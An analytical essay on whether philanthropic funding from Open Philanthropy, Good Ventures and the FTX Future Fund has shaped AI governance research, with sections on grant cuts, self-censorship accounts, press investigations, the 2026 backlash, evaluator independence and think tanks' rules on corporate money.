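Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by about half during 2022, partly because Meta's share price dropped, and it paused most new longtermist commitments after FTX collapsed that autumn. It also became the main funder that affected grantees could turn to. It invited applications from Future Fund grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community, including those who wanted to set their FTX money aside for FTX's creditors. It promised to consider the benefits of stability, but otherwise judged these applications by its usual standard and expected to reject some of them, possibly a sizeable fraction.

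Open Philanthropy was raising its bar for longtermist grants. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) explains how it set the new one. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, and sorted them into tiers. They then worked out how far down the list they could afford to go without running out of capital within about 20 years. Only about 55 percent of Open Philanthropy's own past grantmaking, measured in dollars, would have cleared the new bar. Karnofsky stressed that the other 45 percent had not been bad grants, and that the bar had risen because money was scarcer. He expected to discontinue more grants than usual, while giving organisations time to plan.

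A researcher in AI governance could therefore lose a grant in 2023 without having written anything a funder disliked. Some organisations closed or shrank after the collapse, but this may show only that the budget was tight.

The rescue very probably made the survivors more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Suppose a think tank received 50 percent of its income from Open Philanthropy, 30 percent from the Future Fund and 20 percent from a third donor. Losing the Future Fund would concentrate its income as follows:

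| | Open Philanthropy's share | HHI | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the collapse | 50% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| FTX money gone, nobody replaces it | 71% | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Open Philanthropy replaces all of it | 80% | 0.68 | 1.5 |

Most of the increase in dependence happens before Open Philanthropy does anything, which fits the account in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to grant tens of billions of dollars eventually, so when the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy cut its forecast of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. Yet its own grants in that area did not increase much in 2023, so its share grew mainly because the Future Fund was gone.

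The size of the rescue is hard to establish because Open Philanthropy recorded $753,162 for individuals who had to change their career plans, but listed its grants to affected organisations among its other grants. Stern, who worked on the effort, explained that donors with six-figure sums to give could contribute to Open Philanthropy's programme or ask it to forward applications to them. Forwarding left the final decision to the other donor, but Open Philanthropy was still the point of contact.

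The collapse is a poor test of whether funding changes researchers' conclusions. The two funders shared much of their outlook, so a researcher who moved from one to the other had little reason to write anything different. The release of ChatGPT in the same month also changed what researchers studied, regardless of who funded them.

Some grantees saw a difference between the funders. Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong. In the comments on the resignation letter from Beckstead and colleagues, he wrote that he had preferred FTX's money partly because he expected it to leave Lightcone freer to pursue its own aims. He had taken it even though he was warning colleagues about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty. In the same discussion, a commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, said that the institute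 had often publicly criticised Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder to date. The commenter did not think the criticism had hurt the institute's chances of another grant.

### Good Ventures drops some areas

Good Ventures' decision in 2024 is a better test, because the funder kept operating but changed what it was willing to support. Before the change, in March 2024, Berger had written that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved, and that some choices his staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input.

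In June Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. The exits amounted to less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. Open Philanthropy's giving had recently passed $750 million a year, so 5 percent would be about $38 million. Good Ventures took responsibility for the decision and said it was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work. It had expanded too quickly, and its leaders wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to and had time to follow.

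Neither organisation published a list of what it had dropped. In the comments on Berger's post about the decision, *An update from Good Ventures*, readers compiled a partial list: wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds research, which is the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Berger confirmed only that his staff had wanted to explore digital minds and that Good Ventures did not plan to fund that work. He apologised to grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk".

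A small share of a large funder's budget can make up most of a grantee's income. Good Ventures had paid for much of the recent work on invertebrates and wild animals at Rethink Priorities, a research group that also studies AI. After Good Ventures withdrew, the Navigation Fund agreed to support the group's insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still lacked secure funding months later.

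### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*. He said he was limited by energy, attention and political influence rather than money, and that each additional area used up some of all three. He felt responsible for what his money supported and no longer wanted to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. He had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to defer to others, and wrote, "I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either".

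Many readers took the withdrawal of funding to be about public relations. Moskovitz at first seemed to accept Habryka's guess that reputation was an important factor, then retracted the comment because he thought people were ignoring his other reasons. His account is plausible. Reputation was clearly one concern among several, since he also described anxiety about retribution for his political work in the United States.

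Moskovitz gave an example of why he could not simply hand the money to someone else. In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later, in unrelated work, supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Many people in the city blamed Moskovitz, although he had not voted for Boudin. He had once proposed endowing an independent grantmaker, but his team persuaded him that critics would hold him responsible for its choices too. If he is right, regranting frees grantees from a donor's preferences less than it appears to, because the donor still has a reason to care about every grant the regranter makes.

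### A topic or an association

Habryka mainly objected in the thread that Good Ventures had not really withdrawn from topics. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded, but Lightcone could no longer get a grant. He concluded that the policy was closer to a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. Moskovitz conceded much of this description when he replied that he could not know every grantee and that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed".

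The distinction affects how a grantee behaves. A think tank might receive $2 million a year from Good Ventures for work on chip exports, and another donor might offer it $100,000 to study digital minds. If Good Ventures merely declines to fund digital minds, the think tank can accept the offer without risking its existing grant. If Good Ventures avoids organisations associated with the subject, accepting puts the $2 million at risk. A sensible director would then turn the offer down, and the subject would lose a researcher whom the other donor was willing to fund.

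No published evidence shows a think tank making that choice. The best-documented change in behaviour is at Lightcone itself. Habryka says Lightcone largely stopped work on Lightspeed Grants because Open Philanthropy cut its funding for everything there except LessWrong. Lightspeed Grants was meant to help donors other than Tallinn distribute money, so the cut also removed a possible route to other funding. Another commenter thought it natural for Open Philanthropy to leave the project to Tallinn, who was already backing it. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it.

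In this case, an organisation changed what it did because its money ran out. Habryka's opinions did not change after the loss. He had less reason to be cautious than a director waiting for a grant to be renewed, because Lightcone no longer expected money from Good Ventures.

### Conservative AI policy groups

The most serious charge for AI governance concerns party politics. Moskovitz actively supports the Democratic Party. Habryka argued in a later forum comment that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work even slightly to the right of centre. If so, an AI policy group that wanted to work with Republicans might lose all its funding, so grantees would avoid working with Republicans and AI policy would become more partisan. Habryka labelled the comment speculation but was confident of the broad pattern.

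Muehlhauser, replying for the AI governance team in late 2024, said this was greatly overstated. He said Good Ventures paid for plenty of work that engaged Republicans, including the Horizon Institute's fellowships. Open Philanthropy considered AI policy work for conservative audiences urgent and neglected, and regularly recommended it to other donors. He said those donors had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, but there were too few promising projects to fund.

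But Muehlhauser's first statement did not say whether Good Ventures was among the funders willing to pay for right-of-centre work. When a reader pointed this out, he confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, and that the boundaries were "somewhat fuzzy". The exchange refutes Habryka's strongest claim but supports a weaker one, that Good Ventures had a political limit, that grantees could not see exactly where it lay, and that the funder described it only when someone asked.

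Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) finally stated the limit in a formal publication. It listed "some conservative groups that might do influential and helpful work on AI policy" as an example of work outside Good Ventures' scope. A day earlier, Berger had announced that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and was open to funding work on digital minds again. The two statements are compatible, since Good Ventures could consider more conservative groups and still decline some of them, but a conservative group deciding whether to apply would still have to guess whether it was within scope.

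### Why grantees have to guess

Moskovitz explained part of the silence. He believed that people in effective altruism treated every explanation as a new point to attack, so he chose to be "less legible instead". This spared him arguments, but grantees had to infer the rules from rumours and rejections.

Open Philanthropy's staff may also have been guessing at what their donor, Good Ventures, would accept. In the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claims that a project had to pose an obviously low risk to reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If so, caution would build up, because staff would avoid anything Good Ventures might dislike and applicants would avoid anything staff might dislike. The hosts call the episode "pretty one sided", and Habryka was describing decisions he saw from outside.

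Besides politics, the uncertainty also came from how Karnofsky had set the new bar after the FTX collapse. He had defined it by comparison with particular past grants, so he could give little detail publicly. In the comments on his post, leaders of Rethink Priorities and Lightcone said he could publish how their grants had ranked. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, said that not knowing what longtermist funders wanted made it more hesitant to launch organisations that would need their money. Other readers gave good reasons for keeping the rankings private, including the risk that people would mistake a judgement on one grant for a verdict on a whole organisation.

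In the 2024 thread, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had produced a chilling effect and said he would try to reduce it. His admission shows that he found the complaint credible, but it is weaker evidence of the effect itself, because he was relying on Habryka's reading of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt.

### Whether other donors filled the gaps

Moskovitz rejected the idea that the dropped areas had no other donors, and said Berger's team was already talking to some. Muehlhauser later reported that in a single year Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks, including some that Good Ventures had stopped funding, though he said these donors declined most of its recommendations. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures still accounted for about 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser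 disputed the figure, especially for AI governance, and Habryka conceded that he knew less about that field.

Other donors filled some of the gaps, but it is uncertain how many, because Muehlhauser gave a total without naming the groups or saying what they had lost. Habryka knew of one or two right-of-centre projects that had found funding, though he thought Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them.

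Open Philanthropy's 2025 appeal for more funders is some evidence that the gaps remained large. It estimated that it could typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety. That advantage should have been smaller if other donors had already funded the best of what Good Ventures declined. However, the estimate covers all AI safety work, and part of the advantage comes from the value of having varied funders. Some grantees seek that variety by limiting any one donor's share. Open Philanthropy was also trying to attract donors when it published the figure.

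Even a temporary withdrawal of funding can do damage. Good Ventures stopped funding work on digital minds and resumed about 16 months later. A researcher on a one-year contract would have needed another job before then.

### Looking for a change in conclusions

A proper test of the 2024 case would compare grantees that depended on Good Ventures with similar groups that did not, before and after they learned of its limits:

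effect = (change among dependent groups) − (change among other groups)

The formula's second term is essential because Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024, which gave every policy group in Washington a new reason to court them. Suppose the share of meetings held with Republican offices rose by 10 percentage points at groups that relied on Good Ventures and by 25 points at the others. A before-and-after comparison of the groups that relied on Good Ventures would suggest that the funder's politics had done no harm, while the formula would give an effect of −15 points.

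The same comparison would work for published papers, using blind ratings of how each group's reports treated conservative proposals and digital minds. Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025, which allows a second test. Any work its limits had suppressed should have started to recover after that.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and it would be difficult to tell which groups were affected because the list of dropped areas is missing. The researcher would also have to track groups that closed, since losing them could by itself move the published literature towards the funder's views.

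## Accounts by insiders, journalists and critics

No study has compared grantees before and after they received funding, so people who argue about longtermist money rely mostly on testimony. Researchers have described colleagues who feared offending a funder, and reporters have traced grants to staff in congressional offices. Critics have based much larger claims on these reports, and some of those claims seem to contradict each other.

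### The fight over "Democratising Risk"

The best-known account of self-censorship accompanied *Democratising Risk* (2021), an academic paper by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who were early-career researchers in the field they were criticising. They argued that the study of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) relied on approaches that were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase harm.

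Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the most influential in the field. In a version of their paper for a 2024 anthology, they say this approach defines existential risk as the loss of very large quantities of value, not as human extinction. Its idea of value comes from utilitarianism, longtermism and transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people outgrow human limits. Under this definition, a million years of human survival without industry could count as a catastrophe, because so much potential would go unused. People who care more about virtue, freedom or equality might disagree. Cremer and Kemp object that most people don't share the approach's values and that it suits elites who contribute to the risks. If they are right, a funder who adopts the definition also helps decide which futures researchers treat as disasters.

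In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), Cremer described the reaction to drafts of a paper written with Kemp. The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp had sought out as likely sceptics. Some people, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication. They said privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism would make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in these disputes. Others agreed with the paper but asked not to be named. Cremer wrote of the fears about funding, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

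Several people with influence over grants replied in the thread. One grantmaker promised not to hold such criticisms against the people who made them. A commenter from Open Philanthropy was glad the paper had appeared and said that anyone who predicted the funder would be displeased did not speak for it. The head of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, wanted to fund critiques of popular ideas. William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, offered to help find money for them.

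In a later comment, Cremer found the senior scholars' reasons for fearing Open Philanthropy unconvincing and said that personal experience with its staff suggested the opposite. But those scholars had acted on the fear anyway, and they had power over junior researchers' funding and jobs. In that case, a promise from the funder does little good unless the head of each institute believes it.

The promises are also hard to check. Muehlhauser has since written that a rejection from Open Philanthropy does not reveal the reason for it, so a critic who is turned down cannot tell whether the criticism was a factor.

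Some readers thought the paper deserved its hostile reviews. One commenter said it was poorly argued because it tried to cover too much and often asserted its claims with just a citation or two, and asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined". Cremer replied that the only reviewers who complained of low academic standards were effective altruists whom the paper had upset. That may be true, but it is hard for an author to judge why a reviewer disliked their paper.

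Commenters then discussed whether a funder may drop researchers who keep making bad arguments. One asked why a Christian or animal rights funder should not prefer applicants who share its beliefs. Others replied that agreeing on a starting assumption, such as that animals matter morally, can gradually turn into agreeing with the funder about everything that follows from it. A grantmaker may sincerely believe that a paper is weak when they actually object to its conclusion.

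### How much one account can prove

Cremer's account is credible evidence that some researchers discouraged criticism because they feared for their funding. Cremer published it against self-interest and admitted uncertainty about the most important point. Someone who had advised Cremer at the Future of Humanity Institute vouched for the post's sincerity, though not for its details. The senior scholars remain anonymous, so nobody can ask them what they said or why.

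It is unclear how many researchers held back criticism to protect their funding. Roughly 100 people worked full time on the non-technical side of AI safety in 2022. Whether five of them had done so or 40, the result could be one public account and a handful of private messages. Critics who later took up the subject on the same forum argued that few examples should be expected, because a chilling effect keeps criticism out of print. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the shortage of examples as proof that the field is healthy, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour was. An anonymous survey of everyone in the field would be more useful than further testimony from volunteers.

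Some of the best evidence of steering comes from the funder, Open Philanthropy. In *Managing funder-grantee dynamics responsibly*, its staff acknowledged that when they told a grantee that some activity would be good, the grantee occasionally came back with a major proposal to do it, even when the grantee knew more than the funder and thought it was a bad idea. Staff try to label passing thoughts as such and to say that they defer to the grantee.

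The funder's admission deserves more weight than a critic's suspicion, because a funder has little reason to exaggerate this problem. However, the admission concerns grantees' plans, not their findings. The hope of pleasing a donor is enough to cause the problem, even if no one feels threatened.

### Politico's investigations

Politico brought the subject to a wider audience on 13 October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Some of the fellows were already involved in negotiations over how Congress would regulate AI. A later Politico feature, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, reported that AI and biosecurity staff with Open Philanthropy funding worked in all three Senate offices that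 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had enlisted to look into AI.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed many of these fellows. It received its first $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

The reporting therefore documented who paid and where the fellows worked, but not any instance of a fellow changing a bill to suit the funder. Bordelon attributed the larger worry to critics, who feared that a focus on long-term risks would divert Congress from more immediate rules on technology companies. More than half a dozen researchers told Politico that the network was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. Politico described them as sceptics, so their agreement does not measure opinion in the field, and some of them presumably wanted the same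 officials' attention for other problems.

The claims grew stronger as other outlets repeated them. Politico wrote in a subheading that the network was "potentially" benefiting top AI companies. Naked Capitalism (2023) presented that benefit as the network's purpose in its headline, "'Effective Altruism' Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies to Create Silicon Valley Favoring AI Policies". Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". Open Philanthropy kept a public database of grants at the time, so the funding was hardly secret, although a lobbyist or voter meeting a fellow may not have known who paid the fellow's salary.

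Naked Capitalism also drew attention to RAND and to how many people in the network held several roles at once. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND confirmed that its staff had taken part. Policy institutes routinely advise on drafts, and the timing of the grants does not show that they changed the advice. Comparing that advice with RAND's recommendations from before the grants, or with advice on the same order from experts with other funders, would provide better evidence.

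Open Philanthropy's defenders could also point out that Horizon, not the funder, placed the fellows. Muehlhauser later cited the programme as work that engaged Republicans, which fits poorly with the idea of a partisan operation. It is also hard to infer a funder's influence from a fellow's policy views. The Washington Examiner notes that both effective altruists and national security hawks support export controls on advanced chips, so a fellow who argued for controls might have done so under any funder.

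Open Philanthropy had rivals for influence over AI policy. One critic told Politico that the money was "overwhelmingly lopsided", but was referring to AI fellows and policy staff, not to all AI lobbying. Politico reported in December 2023 that technology companies including Google and Microsoft were also paying for AI fellows in Congress. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, a forum post with extracts from another Politico article, describes an opposing lobby with ties to IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the industrialist Charles Koch.

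### Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By 2025, two years after Bordelon's first article, the accusation had reached the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and presidential adviser who was trying to keep regulation light, relied on Weiss-Blatt's funding totals to charge that groups warning about AI had manufactured public distrust. The phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" became shorthand for the idea. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* later reported that Innovation Council Action, a political group with Sacks's blessing, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections.

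The totals show that donors paid for warnings, but not that the warnings created the distrust. If they had, the public should have worried most about the catastrophes that these donors emphasise. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, an article from the same period, cites a survey in which American voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about such catastrophes, and a Pew study in which about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. Much of the concern in 2025 therefore seems to have had other causes, although a campaign about extinction might still make people more nervous about AI in general.

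### The backlash of autumn 2026

The dispute became much more prominent on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a Twitter thread that drew more than 173 million views. Weeks of news coverage of AI risk followed. The heads of several AI companies endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced systems, as more than 1,000 AI laboratory employees had done in July.

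Opponents answered by attacking effective altruism. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) called it "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its members to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military. Forlini reports that a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the movement of using sanctimonious rhetoric to strong-arm the military. Forlini describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it led to legislation.

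If that was the aim, it had not worked by late September, when a Politico poll found that 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The result fits neither side's theory of influence well, because Coxon's thread came from a former company employee, not a think tank, and hostile government messages did not stop the concern from growing.

Pixel Envy quotes another critic, Nathan Leamer, who told the *New York Post* that a "huge ecosystem" was promoting AI doom with no regard for the consequences. Leamer runs Build American AI, an offshoot of the industry-backed political group Leading the Future. The *Post* also reported that the network had donated $611 million and that 99.8 percent of the candidates who received money were Democrats. That total includes donations to safety organisations and political groups, but a hurried reader could easily take the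 percentage as the share of all the money that went to Democratic politicians.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was spreading such attacks. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets, identify dozens of accounts and sort their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. Each line of attack spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action or Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of the industry's political advocacy.

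Johnston also found many posts from commentators with no known industry ties, and from a few people on the left who dismiss safety fears as industry hype. The spike in the data could have come from a coordinated campaign or from hundreds of people reacting separately to the same viral thread. Because Johnston chose accounts that were promoting the attacks, the sample cannot show what share of all critics had links to industry. Matching wording across posts, or evidence of payment, would make a stronger case for coordination.

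Johnston has a side in this dispute, having founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies. But Johnston concedes in the article that many groups warning about AI are well funded and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism". Coefficient Giving supplies most of the field's philanthropic money, whether or not lobbyists were behind the hostile tweets.

The left-wing magazine Jacobin published a related complaint that autumn. *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argues that the movement increasingly limits its concern to other effective altruists. Its example is Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison, who went to prison for her part in the FTX fraud, for an administrative role. The hire may reflect loyalty within the community, but it is not evidence about the quality of the research that Manifund's donors support.

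### Who counts as an independent evaluator

The AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter in late 2026 on "embedded evaluators", outsiders who would work inside AI companies much as resident inspectors work at nuclear plants. In the letter, the Forum asked frontier companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman replied that many of the Forum's members do not meet that description.

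Bak-Coleman's argument starts with donors who invest in AI companies and also give to charities that help start evaluation groups. Staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Besides Page Hedley's career, Bak-Coleman cites Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR who was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Bak-Coleman allows for exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, and asks readers to report mistakes in the map of connections, which AI tools helped build.

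Bak-Coleman takes a test that METR wrote for staff working on a particular risk assessment and applies it to a whole network of organisations and donors. Under METR's conflict-of-interest policy, those staff are to write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Extending the test is reasonable, because an outsider who would worry about an evaluator's shares in a company might also worry about shares held by the evaluator's main donor.

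Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that BP and Shell are overseen by evaluators called "Cleaner Futures", who are funded by a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". Most people would distrust such evaluators. But the comparison is imperfect, because oil investors rarely pay for research that calls oil a threat to human survival.

The letter and its critic also refer to different relationships. An evaluator that takes no fees from OpenAI can still depend on a donor who owns shares in one of OpenAI's competitors. The Forum would answer much of the criticism if it specified whom evaluators must be independent from and required members to publish their donors' relevant holdings.

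Bak-Coleman's post refers to "crank claims" that AI is about to destroy humanity, so a reader who takes those claims seriously may suspect that the post is really an attack on the evaluators' beliefs. But *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* reaches a similar conclusion, even though its author wants to prevent extinction from superintelligence. It argues that evaluation, the safety community's flagship project, has ended up helping AI companies. Its main examples are Apollo Research, METR and Britain's AI Security Institute. The last of these is a government body, so if the essay is right, philanthropic money cannot be the whole explanation. Any outside tester, whoever funds it, may reassure the public about a product it has no power to stop.

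### From Open Philanthropy to Anthropic

Some ties between funders and companies are public. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and set its bar for longtermist grants after the FTX collapse, joined Anthropic in early 2025. Joe Carlsmith joined that November.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining Open Philanthropy full time in 2019 and later leading its worldview investigations team. The team examined the beliefs behind the funder's choice of causes, which Carlsmith sums up as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". At Anthropic, Carlsmith was to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model. Carlsmith showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, but stressed that it did not represent the views of either.

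These moves matter because Karnofsky and Carlsmith had helped to decide or justify where the money went. A grantmaker who hopes to work at Anthropic might hesitate to fund its harshest critics, and colleagues who stay behind might go easier on a friend's employer. There is no evidence that either of them, or anyone they worked with, did so. Someone who has long worried about dangerous AI may also join a company because safety decisions are made there. Rejected proposals would be better evidence than career histories, especially if grantmakers had turned down critics of Anthropic more often than equally good critics of its competitors.

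Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have become too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to take the lead instead. The claim about closeness can be tested against what people in the movement do, but the objection to letting AI inherit the future is philosophical and would remain even if no effective altruist owned shares in Anthropic or worked there.

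In *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship, and EA*, a 2023 forum discussion, a commenter cites Holly Elmore's claim that many effective altruist institutions avoid funding public campaigns to pause AI development because these could jeopardise their influence with AI companies. If this is right, closeness to AI companies has already limited what the movement will fund. But Elmore is a leading pause campaigner, so she has an interest in the funding decision. Funders might also avoid such campaigns because they think a pause is undesirable or unachievable.

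People who worry about AI safety can, however, oppose Anthropic in public. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the day Williams's article appeared. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that winners of the Nobel and Turing prizes had signed a "MisAnthropic Statement" against the company ahead of the listing. Nine days later, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that had helped to create it.

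But the statement is weaker evidence against Williams than it looks. Its signatories include Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of effective accelerationism, which wants AI to advance as fast as possible, so the list does not represent effective altruists. The statement also has links to the Center for AI Safety, which publishes *AI Frontiers*, the magazine that carried Williams's article. Critics who have broken with effective altruism cannot show that the movement itself is willing to confront Anthropic. Open Philanthropy previously funded the centre, which at least shows that past support does not guarantee that a group will be friendly to companies in which a donor has invested.

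### Exaggerating danger and protecting companies

Sankar accuses the movement of using its money to frighten people in order to restrict AI, while Naked Capitalism argues that the money serves Silicon Valley. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an institute that studies AI's present harms, combines parts of both charges in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022). She argues that effective altruism drives the field's research agenda and has created a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Her institute competes with longtermist projects for attention and grants, as one would expect of a critic who also does research.

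The accusations are compatible. Warnings about a distant catastrophe could distract lawmakers from rules that would cost companies money now, as the critics in Bordelon's reporting feared. A belief that AI is extremely dangerous could also persuade people to start a supposedly safer company, which then has to build powerful models to keep up with its competitors. Talk of danger can also serve as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful.

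They stop being compatible when the warnings lead to demands that would badly hurt the companies. Donors who paid for a successful campaign to ban advanced AI would not be protecting Anthropic's sales. The two accusations therefore make different predictions about policy:

| Policy | If the money mainly spreads fear | If the money mainly protects leading companies | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|
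| Pause or speed limits | Strong support | Opposition or silence | Tallinn favours speed limits; Elmore says many institutions avoid public pause campaigns |
| Outside audits | Support | Support, if smaller competitors find them harder to afford | Coefficient Giving's governance call invited work on audits |
| Liability and antitrust law | Support for liability, little interest in antitrust | Opposition to both | The governance call invited work on both |

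Support for audits does not help decide between the two accusations, because both predict it. Liability and antitrust are more informative. An invitation to study them is some evidence against the theory of protection, although applicants were free to argue against stricter law. The evidence on a pause differs between donors, so a single verdict on "longtermist money" would probably be wrong.

Financial records also can't settle the charge of exaggeration, because they don't show whether the danger is smaller than the warnings suggest. The company chiefs and laboratory employees who called for a slower pace in 2026 did not need Coefficient Giving's grants, so the money does not explain their agreement, although the chiefs may have had commercial reasons.

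To support the charge of protection, critics would need evidence such as a grantmaker's written reason for rejecting a good proposal about an AI pause or Anthropic's conduct. Nobody appears to have published one.

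## Refusing money from for-profit companies

Several organisations that study AI policy refuse donations from companies, while others cap company money or accept it on published terms. A ban is easy for outsiders to understand and removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But most bans don't cover consulting fees, a donor's shares in AI companies or the jobs researchers hope to get. A ban can also make a think tank more dependent on the few philanthropists who remain.

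### GovAI's rule, word by word

GovAI states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it "does not currently accept donations from for-profit organisations". It also promises to refuse any gift it believes "might compromise the independence or accuracy of our work". Outsiders can check whether a donor is a for-profit organisation, but they can't check the second commitment in the same way because it depends on what GovAI believes about the gift.

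When GovAI relaunched as a non-profit, it said it did not "currently accept funding from private companies". A commenter on *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, ofer, criticised this wording and asked whether "private" included publicly traded companies such as Alphabet, which owns DeepMind. Ofer also wanted a rule that would bind GovAI in future, because the possibility of later funding could create a conflict of interest now. Ofer doubted that GovAI should judge the gifts it was offered, since the judgement would be subjective and the money "very tempting".

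The later wording clearly covers listed companies, since they are for-profit organisations. It keeps the word "currently", so a GovAI researcher can still imagine OpenAI as a future donor. The word may be ordinary caution, since a board can repeal its own rules. GovAI could meet most of the objection by promising to announce any change a year before taking company money.

GovAI also replaced "funding" with "donations", which narrowed the rule, perhaps by accident. A consulting fee is funding, but it is not a donation.

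GovAI still judges doubtful gifts itself. Joseph Miller, who directs the campaign group PauseAI UK, describes an alternative for anonymous donations, in which the group's board checks each one before the group accepts it. Miller sits on that board, but none of the other members has ever been paid for PauseAI work. Unpaid board members are not neutral, but their income does not depend on accepting a donation.

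GovAI's policy is also out of date. A copy from May 2026 still described Effective Ventures as a temporary sponsor, although GovAI left it in 2024, and still named Allan Dafoe as chair of the advisory board. GovAI (2026) describes its current legal structure correctly in a privacy notice from July 2026, but it does not appear to have published a newer version of the conflict-of-interest policy. The ban probably still applies, since the institutional funders GovAI thanked for 2025 were all philanthropic, but a reader cannot tell what date the policy's "currently" refers to.

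### Other ways to write the rule

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has a stricter ban. It accepts no "funding" from for-profit organisations, which would normally include fees, and it does not qualify the ban with the word "currently". Only philanthropic organisations and individuals pay for its work. IAPS is a sponsored project of the think tank Rethink Priorities and answers to its board, so the ban fully protects IAPS's independence only if Rethink Priorities has a similar one.

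The AI Now Institute, which studies surveillance and the concentration of power in the technology industry, has also refused corporate donations since mid-2022. One of its two statements of this policy also includes the word "currently". Its money comes from foundations, and most of it is not tied to particular projects. AI Now focuses on AI's present social harms, so longtermist groups are not the only ones that refuse company money.

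FAR.AI, a technical safety research group, instead caps funding from for-profit AI developers at 10 percent of its yearly revenue, including money from charities acting on a developer's behalf. It charges companies market rates where practical, so that its donors do not subsidise them. It has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It may sign confidentiality agreements about unreleased models, but not ones that would stop it from commenting on publicly available models.

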